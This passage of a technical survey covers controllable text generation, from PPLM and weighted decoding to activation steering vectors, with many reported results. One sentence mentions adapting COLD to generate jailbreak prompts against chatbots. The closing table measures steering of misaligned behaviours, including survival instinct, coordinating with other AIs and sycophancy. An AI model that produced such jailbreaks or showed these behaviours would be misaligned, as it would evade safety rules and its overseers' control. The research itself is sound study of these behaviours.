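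Two later studies used thousands of natural prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) measured how often at least one of several continuations was toxic according to Perspective API, an automatic classifier of online comments. For GPT-2, PPLM lowered this rate from 88 to 49 percent on toxic prompts and from 48 to 17 percent on non-toxic ones. However, PPLM was so slow that it generated only ten continuations per prompt, compared with GPT-2's 25, so it had fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If all prompts were equally likely to lead to toxic text, this difference alone would lower 48 percent to 23. Prompts vary, so the difference has a smaller effect than that, but unless the researchers corrected for it, the figures overstate PPLM's benefit.

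Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a smaller benefit with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. On the same measure, PPLM lowered the rate from 87 to 76 percent on toxic prompts and from 44 to 25 percent on non-toxic ones. A simple filter lowered the rates much further, to 31 and 5 percent. It generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated safe, or the least toxic if none was. The filter's classifier was stronger than PPLM's single layer, which may explain part of the difference. Still, as with the sentiment results, choosing among several samples is hard to beat when a model often produces acceptable text unaided.

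Welbl and colleagues report that basic methods of reducing toxicity also made their models worse at text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. A model could therefore look safer on prompts like the three above partly because it had become less able to write about the people they name.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

Dathathri and colleagues also deliberately paired openings with odd topics, and doubled or tripled the step size for these pairs. When steered toward politics, GPT-2 generated "The horse is the most powerful tool of government" and attributed the line to George Washington.

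*PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) repeated one of these pairs, "The potato" with the military word list. With the published code and its default settings, only one of three texts contained a military word, and the context was closer to cooking. With the settings tuned as the PPLM repository recommends, all three texts contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes. The original published example was also much richer in military words than any text the replication produced. Three texts per setting are too few to call the original result wrong, but they suggest it was a favorable example.

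The researchers then tried 400 random combinations of step size, penalty weight, fusion weight and the number of tokens for which PPLM updates the cache. They tested each combination on 31 pairs of prompt and word list. Higher values of all four settings lowered perplexity, while a smaller step size and a lower fusion weight gave more varied text. They concluded that there is a trade-off between fluency and diversity.

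Raising any of these settings except the penalty weight makes the steering stronger, which should not make text more fluent. But stronger steering does make text more repetitive, and repetition lowers perplexity. So the conflict may instead be largely between diversity and a faulty measure of fluency.

Word lists had a further weakness. With a list of 50 machine-learning terms, PPLM mostly steered toward "feature" and "dataset", the most common words on it. To test this, the researchers used a list of four words, "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the resulting texts were about sport. This follows from the score, whose gradient favors the listed words that are already most probable. Their remedy gives each word a weight vᵢ:

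log p(a|x) = log( v₁ · pₜ₊₁[w₁] + … + vₖ · pₜ₊₁[wₖ] )

If "sport" is 100 times as probable as "classify", a weight of 100 on "classify" gives the two words equal influence. With higher weights on the rarer words, the texts moved from sport toward technical subjects.

A well-chosen prompt often worked better than any word list. With no prompt and a list of question words, PPLM produced no questions, but with the prompt "What" and a list containing only the question mark, it produced good ones. The machine-learning list without a prompt gave vaguely technical text, while the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." gave text about machine learning without any list. The researchers judged these results by reading examples, and steering without a prompt is unusually hard, but the prompt seems to have determined the subject more than the gradient did.

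The last experiment used lists of the most common English words to make text simpler. Steering toward the 1,000 most common words raised their share of the text from 61 to 79 percent, but the text was not clearly easier to read, since its scores improved on two standard readability formulas and worsened on two others. At a large step size, sentences began with lowercase letters because the list contained only lowercase words. Perplexity fell from 33.2 to 23.8, as one would expect when a text uses more common words, whether or not it reads better.

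### Chatbots and the cost of generation

Madotto and colleagues applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. They steered its replies toward six properties: positive, negative, phrased as a question, or about science and technology, business or sport. They trained the classifiers on film reviews, news articles and single sentences, so they needed no labelled conversations. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) gives the full results, averaged over the six properties. Each method generated ten replies and kept the one that the steering classifier scored highest.

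| Method | Perplexity | Steering classifier (%) | External classifier (%) | Dist-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT alone | 39.6 | 46.5 | 32.9 | 0.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 53.0 | 50.2 | 34.5 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 45.9 | 73.3 | 49.5 | 0.24 |
| Adapters | 41.6 | 96.5 | 70.0 | 0.17 |

PPLM raised the external classifier's score by 17 points over reranking alone. It raised the steering classifier's score by 27 points, so some of the measured gain was specific to the classifier whose gradient it followed. The benefit also depended on how often the chatbot already gave the desired kind of reply. The share of replies about science and technology was already 91 percent, because Reddit users discuss technology so much, and rose only to 93 percent. The share of negative replies rose from 19 to 52 percent.

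In 4,200 judgements, human judges found that PPLM's replies had the desired property more often than those of weighted decoding or DialoGPT alone. The methods did not differ significantly in how human their replies seemed, but judges often answered "both", which makes small differences hard to detect.

The main obstacle was speed. At 148.5 seconds per token, a 15-token reply from the chatbot would take 37 minutes. In other tests, PPLM was about 50 to 70 times slower than ordinary generation. *GeDi* (2020), which introduced a faster way of controlling GPT-2, reports 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, against 0.06 without steering. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports 14 seconds per continuation against 0.2. This slowdown is roughly what one would expect from 22 forward and ten backward passes per token, as a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward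 one. Madotto and colleagues don't explain why their chatbot was so much slower, but older hardware and the ten candidate replies may account for part of it.

They solved this by using PPLM only to produce training data. They generated steered replies for several hundred conversation histories and trained an adapter for each property on those replies. An adapter is a set of small extra layers inserted into the model, whose original weights stay fixed. Each adapter added less than 1.5 percent to the number of parameters. With an adapter, the chatbot generated a token in 0.123 seconds, about 1,200 times faster than with PPLM.

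The adapters also steered better than PPLM, which had produced their training data. Their replies had lower perplexity, and human judges preferred them on the desired property. This is probably because PPLM's mistakes vary from one reply to the next, while all the replies share the intended style, so the adapters learn mostly the style.

But the adapters' replies were less varied, as the Dist-1 column shows. Negative replies relied heavily on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst", and replies could seem abrupt in conversations that left little room for the desired style. Each new property also required its own set of PPLM replies and a training run, so users could no longer just plug in another classifier.

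## Reweighting words and sampling whole sentences

PPLM was slow because it ran the language model many times for every token, and its gradient accounted for only the next word. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers kept the classifier but stopped changing the activations. Some changed the next-token probabilities directly, which eliminated the gradient and most of the computation. Others kept the gradient but applied it to a whole sentence at once. Nearly all of these experiments used GPT-2, so their figures are out of date.

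### Three ways to reweight the next token

In PPLM's own tests, weighted decoding was a weak competitor that judged each text as it stood after one more token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to make a prediction instead. It reads the text so far plus one candidate token and estimates how likely the finished text is to have the property a. FUDGE multiplies this estimate by the language model's probability for the token:

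p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · p(a | x₁…xᵢ)

This is Bayes' rule for a single token. With a perfect classifier, drawing tokens one by one from this distribution would produce exact samples from p(x|a), with no need to score every possible text. The hard part is the classifier, which has to predict how the language model will continue. Yang and Klein therefore took ten million texts sampled from GPT-2, cut each off at random points, and trained their topic classifier to predict what came later. To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

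*GeDi* gets its classifier from a small language model trained with control codes, as in CTRL. With the code for the desired property, this model gives a text the probability p⁺, and with the opposite code it gives p⁻. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the two into a classifier:

p(a | x₁…xᵢ) = p⁺(x₁…xᵢ) / ( p⁺(x₁…xᵢ) + p⁻(x₁…xᵢ) )

GeDi raises this result to a power ω, the steering strength, and multiplies it by the large model's next-token probability. GeDi is faster than FUDGE because a language model outputs probabilities for the entire vocabulary at once, so one pass per code scores every candidate token, whereas FUDGE has to run its classifier on each candidate. GeDi also corrects p⁺ and p⁻ for the length of the text. This weakens the effect of any single word, so the recommended ω is as high as 30.

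Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier altogether. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the desired property (the expert) and another on text with the opposite property (the anti-expert). DExperts adds the difference between their logits, z⁺ and z⁻, to the logits z of the main model:

p̃(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, where p⁺ and p⁻ are now next-token probabilities. Before the addition, DExperts removes every token that has a low probability under the main model, so the experts can't introduce a word that doesn't fit.

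Suppose the text so far is "The service was", the target is positive sentiment and only three words can follow. FUDGE's classifier rates the chance of a positive text at 0.1 after "slow", 0.9 after "friendly" and 0.3 after "not". The positive model gives the three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the negative model gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Ignoring GeDi's length correction and treating the opening as neutral, the new probabilities are:

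| Next word | Language model | FUDGE | GeDi (ω = 1) | DExperts (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| friendly | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For "friendly", FUDGE computes 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 and divides by the total for the three words, 0.34. The word "not" has no sentiment of its own, but FUDGE lowers its probability because reviews that continue with it are usually negative.

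GeDi and DExperts weight words differently, even though they use the same two models here. GeDi's class probability can't exceed 1 and is 0.5 for a neutral word, so at ω = 1 a favored word gains at most a factor of two over a neutral one. The ratio in DExperts has no such limit. It is 6 for "friendly", and at α = 2 the word's probability would rise to 0.95.

### How they compared with PPLM

Yang and Klein repeated PPLM's topic test, running PPLM without reranking. Annotators judged 74 percent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's, and rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. Perplexity was 40.7 for FUDGE, 43.1 for PPLM and 37.1 for GPT-2 alone. FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

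Looking ahead seems to have mattered a great deal. A simpler version that only raised the logits of the listed words often repeated them and scored 2.50 for fluency. When steered toward space, FUDGE first wrote about "a mysterious ship" and reached the listed word "Earth" a few words later.

Yang and Klein also gave each system the first line of a Shakespeare couplet. The second line had to rhyme, keep the metre and end a sentence. FUDGE managed this in 44 percent of cases and PPLM in none. PPLM's classifiers read GPT-2's last layer, and they were very poor at predicting rhyme and metre, probably because that layer holds little usable information about sound. A gradient can't help if the classifier that supplies it doesn't recognise the property. FUDGE's couplets did have a higher perplexity, 70.9 to PPLM's 60.8. (Shakespeare's own second lines passed the automatic check only 45 percent of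 the time, since it rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.)

*GeDi* reports stronger control than PPLM at more than 30 times the speed. Liu and colleagues then tested all the methods except FUDGE on GPT-2 Large. The toxicity column gives the share of non-toxic prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The sentiment columns are for neutral prompts steered toward positive text.

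| Method | Toxic (%) | Perplexity (toxicity) | Positive (%) | Perplexity (sentiment) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8 | 32.6 | 52.7 | 142.1 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 58.4 | 0.28 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 94.5 | 45.8 | 0.33 |

DExperts was about 76 times faster than PPLM and much more effective. The speed difference is solid, but PPLM's near-total failure here is suspicious because *RealToxicityPrompts* and Welbl and colleagues both found that PPLM clearly reduced toxicity on the same kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues chose PPLM's step size on 20 toxicity prompts and lacked the resources to repeat the search for sentiment. They attribute its high perplexity on sentiment to occasional extremely bad texts, as one would expect if the step were too large.

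The score for DExperts may also be somewhat inflated, because its experts and the classifier that judged sentiment were trained on the same collection of film reviews. In a later test by other researchers, a classifier trained on film reviews rated 91 percent of DExperts' texts positive, while one trained on Yelp reviews rated 83 percent positive. Human judges still preferred DExperts to PPLM on sentiment when the prompt's sentiment was the opposite of the target.

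Weighted decoding also has the practical advantage of requiring no access to the model's activations. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and lowered the toxicity rate from 52 to 11 percent. DExperts also needed little training data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi.

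These methods replaced PPLM as the standard for comparison, and their central ideas stayed in use after researchers moved on from GPT-2. In 2024, some of the DExperts researchers used the same subtraction to transfer the effect of fine-tuning from a small model to a much larger one. Other methods score unfinished text, as FUDGE did, using probes to choose among a reasoning model's possible continuations.

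### Why a constant weight harms fluency

All these methods have a strength setting, and raising it makes the text worse. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) traced much of the damage to using the same weight at every position. Their example is PPLM steered toward the military with the opening "The potato". At a high strength, the text called the potato a great food staple and "one of the world's first". GPT-2's top candidates for the next word were words like "vegetables" and "crops", but PPLM ranked "war" first, wrote "war weapons" and soon degenerated into "war war for war".

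Their remedy, called CAT-PAW, multiplies the weight λ by a factor f that changes from token to token:

p(x|a) ∝ ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · p(a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)^(λ·fᵢ)

In the simpler of two versions, fᵢ is S/τ, where S is the total probability that the unsteered model gives to a list of keywords and τ is a threshold. If τ is 0.05, the weight falls to a tenth of λ when military words have a total probability of 0.005 after "the world's first", and rises to five times λ when they have 0.25 after "the British". In the potato example, CAT-PAW let GPT-2 write "major crops" and brought in the British navy a sentence later, where "navy" was already among GPT-2's top candidates.

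PPLM's scaling for topics had a similar aim, but its word-list score works against that aim. The score is log S, where S is the total probability of the listed words. Its gradient shrinks as S grows, so the push is strongest where those words are least likely. Multiplying the gradient by S reverses this when S is small, because S · ∇ log S = ∇S. Apart from PPLM's rescaling of each step, CAT-PAW's factor therefore replaces the gradient of the log probability with the gradient of the probability.

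Gu and colleagues varied the strength of four methods on GPT-2 Medium and fitted a line to perplexity against positivity, the sentiment classifier's probability that the text was positive. A slope of 137 means that perplexity rises by 13.7 when positivity rises by ten percentage points. The last two columns give the positivity at each method's best setting.

| Method | Slope, constant weight | Slope, CAT-PAW | Positivity, constant weight (%) | Positivity, CAT-PAW (%) |
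|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 137 | 57 | 53 | 58 |
| GeDi | 82 | 36 | 55 | 60 |
| DExperts | 65 | 30 | 65 | 65 |
| FUDGE | 72 | 18 | 52 | 58 |

The slopes fell by more than half. The counts of distinct words barely changed, so repetition doesn't explain the lower perplexity. But the test used only two prompts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 texts each. Human ratings improved less. PPLM's fluency rating rose from 2.73 to 3.03 out of 5 on sentiment, and from 3.54 to 3.63 on the military topic.

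The constant-weight figures also allow a fairer comparison with PPLM. When its strength was chosen as carefully as the other methods', PPLM matched FUDGE and was close to GeDi on these two prompts, and only DExperts was clearly better.

CAT-PAW depends on its keyword list. "Tank" and "company" also have everyday meanings, which made the military topic harder to steer, and no word list captures a property such as clickbait. The second version replaces the list with a small trained network that predicts how relevant the next token will be to the property. It generally did worse than the list, probably because its automatically labelled training data was noisy.

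### Energy functions and Langevin sampling

A method that writes from left to right can't change an earlier word. If a story has a fixed ending, the sentence before it has to lead to it, and a model conditioned only on the beginning may write one that doesn't. Methods that use gradients over a whole sequence avoid this by starting with a complete draft and revising all its tokens together.

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, describe the desired text with an energy function, which assigns each text y a number that is lower the better the text meets the requirements:

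E(y) = −Σᵢ λᵢ · fᵢ(y), p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

Each fᵢ scores one requirement, such as fluency, and λᵢ is its weight. If the two scores are log p(x) and log p(a|x) and both weights are 1, p(y) is the product from Bayes' rule. Z, the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts, is impossible to compute.

Langevin sampling gets around Z. It repeats one update many times:

y ← y − η · ∇E(y) + noise

Z is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The gradient step moves the draft toward lower energy, and the random noise keeps it from settling in the nearest low point. With small steps and noise of variance 2η, the draft spends time in each region in proportion to exp(−E), so stopping after many steps gives a sample from p(y). The image generator of Nguyen and colleagues used the same form of update.

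The update requires a draft that can change by small amounts. COLD therefore represents each position by 50,257 adjustable logits, one per vocabulary entry, and proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-2 writes an ordinary draft, and COLD keeps its logits as the starting point.
2. The softmax turns each position's logits into probabilities, and the model reads the resulting average of word embeddings, as in PPLM.
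3. COLD computes the energy and its gradient, and updates every position at once.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times while reducing the noise from 1 to 0.01.
5. Moving from left to right, it picks at each position the token with the highest adjusted logit among those that GPT-2 considers most probable there.

At COLD's step size of 0.1, exact sampling requires noise with a variance of 0.2. The variance drops below this by step 500, so for most of the run COLD is closer to searching for one good text than to drawing a fair sample.

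Any differentiable score, including a classifier's, can serve as a requirement, but Qin and colleagues mainly tested required words and fixed surrounding text. In one task, COLD wrote the missing middle sentence of a story. People rated the story's overall coherence at 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.70 when GPT-2 XL was given only the beginning, but they rated its grammar lower, at 4.44 compared with 4.57. In another task, the text had to contain a given set of words. COLD included 94.5 percent of them, compared with 91 percent for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for this task. But COLD's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 compared with 29 and a human fluency rating of 2.07 out of 3 compared with 2.53. Requirements also conflict with one another. In the story task, removing any one of the three constraints improved grammar but reduced overall coherence.

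### Thresholds instead of weights

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which applies Langevin sampling to a classifier. MuCoLa represents each token by its embedding (1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large) instead of a logit for every vocabulary entry. This saves enough memory for it to handle 500 tokens, while a version with full logits ran out of memory beyond 20. After each update, MuCoLa moves every vector to the nearest real token's embedding. Without this step, most of the low-energy results were garbled text, which PPLM's safeguards were also meant to prevent.

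MuCoLa also replaces the fixed weight with a threshold. If f(y) is the classifier's estimate that a text is toxic and ε is the highest acceptable value, the energy is:

E(y) = −log p(y) + λ · ( f(y) − ε )

After each step, MuCoLa adds a multiple of f(y) − ε to λ, keeping λ at or above zero. If ε is 0.01 and the draft is rated 0.30, λ keeps growing and the classifier's gradient gains influence. Once the rating falls below ε, λ shrinks toward zero, and at zero only the language model's own term remains. CAT-PAW also varies the classifier's influence, but from one position to the next rather than between revisions.

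On the toxicity test that Liu and colleagues had used, 8.8 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation with MuCoLa, compared with 11.8 percent for DExperts with small experts. MuCoLa's perplexity was 29.9, closer to unsteered GPT-2's 25.5 than DExperts' 38.2. For sentiment, Kumar and colleagues combined two classifiers, one trained on film reviews and one on Yelp reviews, and used PPLM's 15 openings:

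| Method | Positive (%) | Perplexity | Judged grammatical (%) | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 61.3 | 38.6 | 78.7 | 0.90 |
| DExperts | 95.4 | 55.4 | 81.6 | 0.89 |
| MuCoLa | 96.0 | 28.9 | 76.7 | 0.77 |

MuCoLa's texts have better perplexity than unsteered text, which is a warning sign because repetition can also improve perplexity. They contain fewer distinct word pairs, and many of the 50-token texts had repetitive endings. Kumar and colleagues report that a stricter toxicity threshold left perplexity about the same, and conclude that the method doesn't trade fluency for control. However, they acknowledge that stricter constraints reduced variety, so perplexity misses part of the tradeoff.

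Scoring the whole text helps the classifier because it works on complete sentences, like those it was trained on, and doesn't have to predict how a fragment will end. But the user has to fix the length in advance, and sampling is slow. MuCoLa took 15 to 20 times as long as left-to-right methods, and COLD needed 34 seconds per text with GPT-2 XL. The classifier is also harder to swap than the "plug and play" in PPLM's name suggests. It must use the language model's own embeddings, so Kumar and colleagues had to retrain theirs. Sampling also can't reconcile conflicting requirements. MuCoLa failed about 90 percent of the time when a text had to be positive and contain a typically negative word, or the reverse.

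Left-to-right generation remained the norm for ordinary text. In 2024, Qin and other researchers adapted COLD to write prompts that make chatbots break their safety rules, a task where slow generation matters less.

### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

COLD and MuCoLa force continuous revision onto models trained to write word by word. A diffusion model learns to revise from the start. During training, noise gradually obscures the vectors that represent a text, and the model learns to remove it. To generate text, *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) starts from pure noise and turns it into word vectors over many steps. Every intermediate state is continuous, so a classifier's gradient can adjust it directly. If zₜ is the state with t steps left, the guided update follows:

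∇ log p(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, a) = ∇ log p(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ) + ∇ log p(a | zₜ₋₁)

The two terms have the same roles as in Nguyen and colleagues' image generator. The classifier's gradient affects the entire text while its structure is still forming, which helps with requirements such as a given sentence structure. Across six control tasks, Diffusion-LM's success rate was almost double that of earlier methods and competitive with fine-tuning. However, it had higher perplexity, generated text much more slowly and took longer to train. It also required a new language model, so it could not be used to steer an existing one.

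The classifier has to work on half-denoised vectors, which ordinary classifiers are not trained on. SSD-LM, another model from 2022, avoids this by running the diffusion over the vocabulary itself. The survey *Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that this lets SSD-LM use existing classifiers without adapting them.

Diffusion language models have since grown to billions of parameters, but many of the newer ones corrupt and restore whole tokens, so they lack the continuous word vectors that Diffusion-LM's gradient adjusted. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steer four such models without a classifier's gradient. They add fixed shifts to selected internal features, which they find with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. In one model, the topic was half formed after 2 percent of the denoising steps, while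 sentiment took 23 percent. Steering at the same strength throughout damaged the text, while concentrating it on the steps where the property was forming gave a better balance of control and quality. These results resemble CAT-PAW's, but concern when to steer during denoising rather than where to steer in the text.

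## Adding fixed steering vectors to activations

PPLM computes a new gradient for every token. If the activation direction that makes text more positive were roughly the same in every sentence, researchers could find it once, store it as a steering vector, and avoid much of that computation. From 2022 onward, several groups showed that this often works. Using a stored vector takes little more than one addition per token, so it was practical for models much larger than GPT-2.

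### Vectors that reproduce a sentence

The first steering vectors for transformers still came from gradients. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a single vector that would make an unmodified GPT-2 write a chosen sentence word for word. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each sentence x, they added a random vector z to the activations at one layer, then adjusted z over as many as 500 gradient steps to maximise the probability of the sentence:

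log p(x | z) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

This gradient comes from GPT-2's own predictions instead of a classifier, and generation no longer needs it once the search is over.

The researchers tested 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. They measured how closely GPT-2's output matched each sentence using BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. Adding z at layer 6 gave a score of 99.8 when they added it only at the first token and 100 at every token. Adding it at the input embeddings gave 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7. A fixed vector just before the output favors the same words at every position, so it can hardly produce a particular sequence. Nearly all later methods also steer in the middle layers.

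*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the idea to a 2019 experiment with recurrent networks, the type of language model that transformers replaced. A vector could make those models reproduce a sentence too, but finding the vector was very slow.

To change a sentence's sentiment, Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews and averaged each group. They then shifted the sentence's own vector by the difference:

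z_new = z + λ · (z̄₊ − z̄₋)

Steering toward positive sentiment left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged at a strength λ of 1, but changed it to "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. Steering toward negative sentiment turned "the taste is excellent!" into repetitions of "bitter" and "taste" at 1.5, and produced "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2. Overall, the method did about as well on this task as an autoencoder trained on labelled data.

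The method saved little computation because it needed a separate search for every sentence it rewrote. Its lasting contribution was the difference in means, which subtracts one average from another. Later researchers applied this to the activations a model computes anyway, which made the search unnecessary.

### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only two short prompts. Their method, Activation Addition or ActAdd, works as follows for positive sentiment:

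1. The model reads "Love" and "Hate" separately, and ActAdd records the residual stream at a chosen layer. Spaces pad the shorter prompt if the lengths differ.
2. ActAdd subtracts the second recording from the first, token by token.
3. It multiplies the difference by a coefficient c and adds the result at the same layer to the first few tokens of the user's prompt.
4. The model continues as usual.

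ActAdd applies the update h ← h + c · (h₊ − h₋) only to the opening tokens. The update affects later tokens through the key-value cache, as PPLM's edits do.

The layer and the coefficient come from a simple search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. With the pair "Anger" and "Calm" and a coefficient of 10, the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it changed. GPT-2 XL stayed coherent even with a random vector of that length, but a coefficient of 100 with a vector for weddings produced broken sentences. The second prompt also matters, since "Love" without "Hate" had no visible effect in the published example.

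In the main sentiment test, models continued 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment. An outside classifier judged success, and another language model measured perplexity.

| Model and direction | Success, unsteered (%) | Success, ActAdd (%) | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, ActAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5 | 56.4 | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5 | 43.2 | 9.0 | 24.2 |
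| LLaMA-3, negative to positive | 41.7 | 66.9 | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA-3, positive to negative | 13.8 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

The vector clearly changed the sentiment, but perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. Turner and colleagues report the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but this result depends on using LLaMA-3, which is newer than OPT. On OPT, the weighted-decoding method PREADD succeeded more often than ActAdd, in 62.4 percent of cases, but with a much higher perplexity of 67.1. Part of that perplexity gap probably arises because ActAdd's texts were sampled from only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 30 percent, while PREADD's were sampled from the full distribution.

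Average toxicity on ordinary prompts fell from 0.134 to 0.112 with OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 with LLaMA-3. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, the wedding vector hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions. But some vectors did not transfer between models. On a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, the anger vector failed, as did one meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

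Turner and colleagues call PPLM "an early antecedent" and classify it as a gradient-based search run anew for each query. The first advantage they list for ActAdd over fine-tuning is that it needs no backward passes. This is also an advantage over PPLM, which needs them for every token. Their result tables don't include PPLM, so the paper gives no evidence that ActAdd controls text better than PPLM does. One row is labeled "gradient-guided", but it is for Air-Decoding, which reweights next-token probabilities.

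### Selected attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed a much smaller part of the network to make its answers more truthful. Attention in each layer is split into several heads that work independently. LLaMA-7B, their main model, has 1,024 heads across all its layers.

To find the relevant ones, the researchers trained a linear probe on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3 percent of the time. The method, known as ITI, changes only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes:

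x ← x + α · σ · θ

Here x is the head's activation and θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. The probe's weights can replace θ, and moving x along them is equivalent to one gradient step. σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, so α gives the size of the shift in standard deviations. The researchers set α to 15 after testing several values.

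ITI adds the same vector each time the model generates a token, so users can store that vector in the attention layers' existing bias terms. The steered model then runs as fast as the original.

The benchmark, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models classified whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. ITI raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent for Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 percent for Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved much less, from 27.8 to 31.9 percent.

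When each method could use only 5 percent of the questions, prompting with example answers improved LLaMA-7B's score more than ITI did. ITI raised the score from 30.5 to 43.5 percent, prompting raised it to 49.5, and using both raised it to 51.4. At high steering strengths, the model increasingly replied "I have no comment", which is never false but gives the user no information.

### Principal components and contrast vectors

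*Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced another way to find the direction. For honesty, the model processes each statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a difference vector for each statement. The steering vector, which the paper calls a reading vector, is the first principal component of these difference vectors, the direction along which they vary most.

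Principal component analysis measures variation around the average, so it could miss a direction that all the differences share. The method therefore reverses the sign of every second difference, which makes the shared direction the main source of variation. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

The paper describes three ways to apply a vector v to an activation R:

- **Adding or subtracting:** R ± v strengthens or weakens the property.
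- **Amplifying:** R + sign(R · v) · v pushes the activation further in whichever direction it already leans.
- **Removing:** R − (R · v / ‖v‖²) · v deletes the part of the activation that lies along v.

The user chooses a coefficient that scales the effect. The paper warns that a reading vector pushes in the same direction whatever the input, and it also tests an alternative called a contrast vector. To compute this vector, the method runs the model on each input twice, with opposite instructions such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and takes the difference between the activations. To steer several layers, it starts with the earliest and recomputes the vector at each one, because changing one layer affects all later ones.

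The main comparison used TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and two Llama 2 chat models:

| Method | 7B model (%) | 13B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of ActAdd | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Trained adapter | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The two stored vectors raised accuracy by between 3 and 7 points, and the contrast vector raised it by 17 and 18. Adapting the vector to each input therefore helped a lot here and required no gradient, but it needed more than three times the usual computation. The adapter avoids most of the extra computation because it is trained to reproduce the effect of the contrast vectors. Madotto and colleagues had used adapters in the same way to replace PPLM.

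### Averages over many pairs

A vector from one pair of prompts also contains whatever else distinguishes those two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the answer that shows a certain behaviour and one for the answer that doesn't. With a(q, c) as the activation at the answer letter c after question q, the vector is:

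v = (1/N) · Σ [ a(q, c₊) − a(q, c₋) ]

The two texts in a pair differ in a single token, the answer letter. If the answer showing the behaviour is A about as often as it is B, the effect of the letters averages out. The method, called CAA, multiplies v by a fixed strength and adds it to the residual stream at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

The main test used 50 new questions for each of seven behaviours. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, with multipliers of −1, 0 and 1:

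| Behaviour | Vector subtracted (%) | Unsteered (%) | Vector added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 20 | 22 | 39 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 45 | 57 | 83 |
| Hallucination | 42 | 54 | 78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 44 | 49 | 66 |
| Survival instinct | 28 | 35 | 63 |
| Sycophancy | 56 | 63 | 60 |
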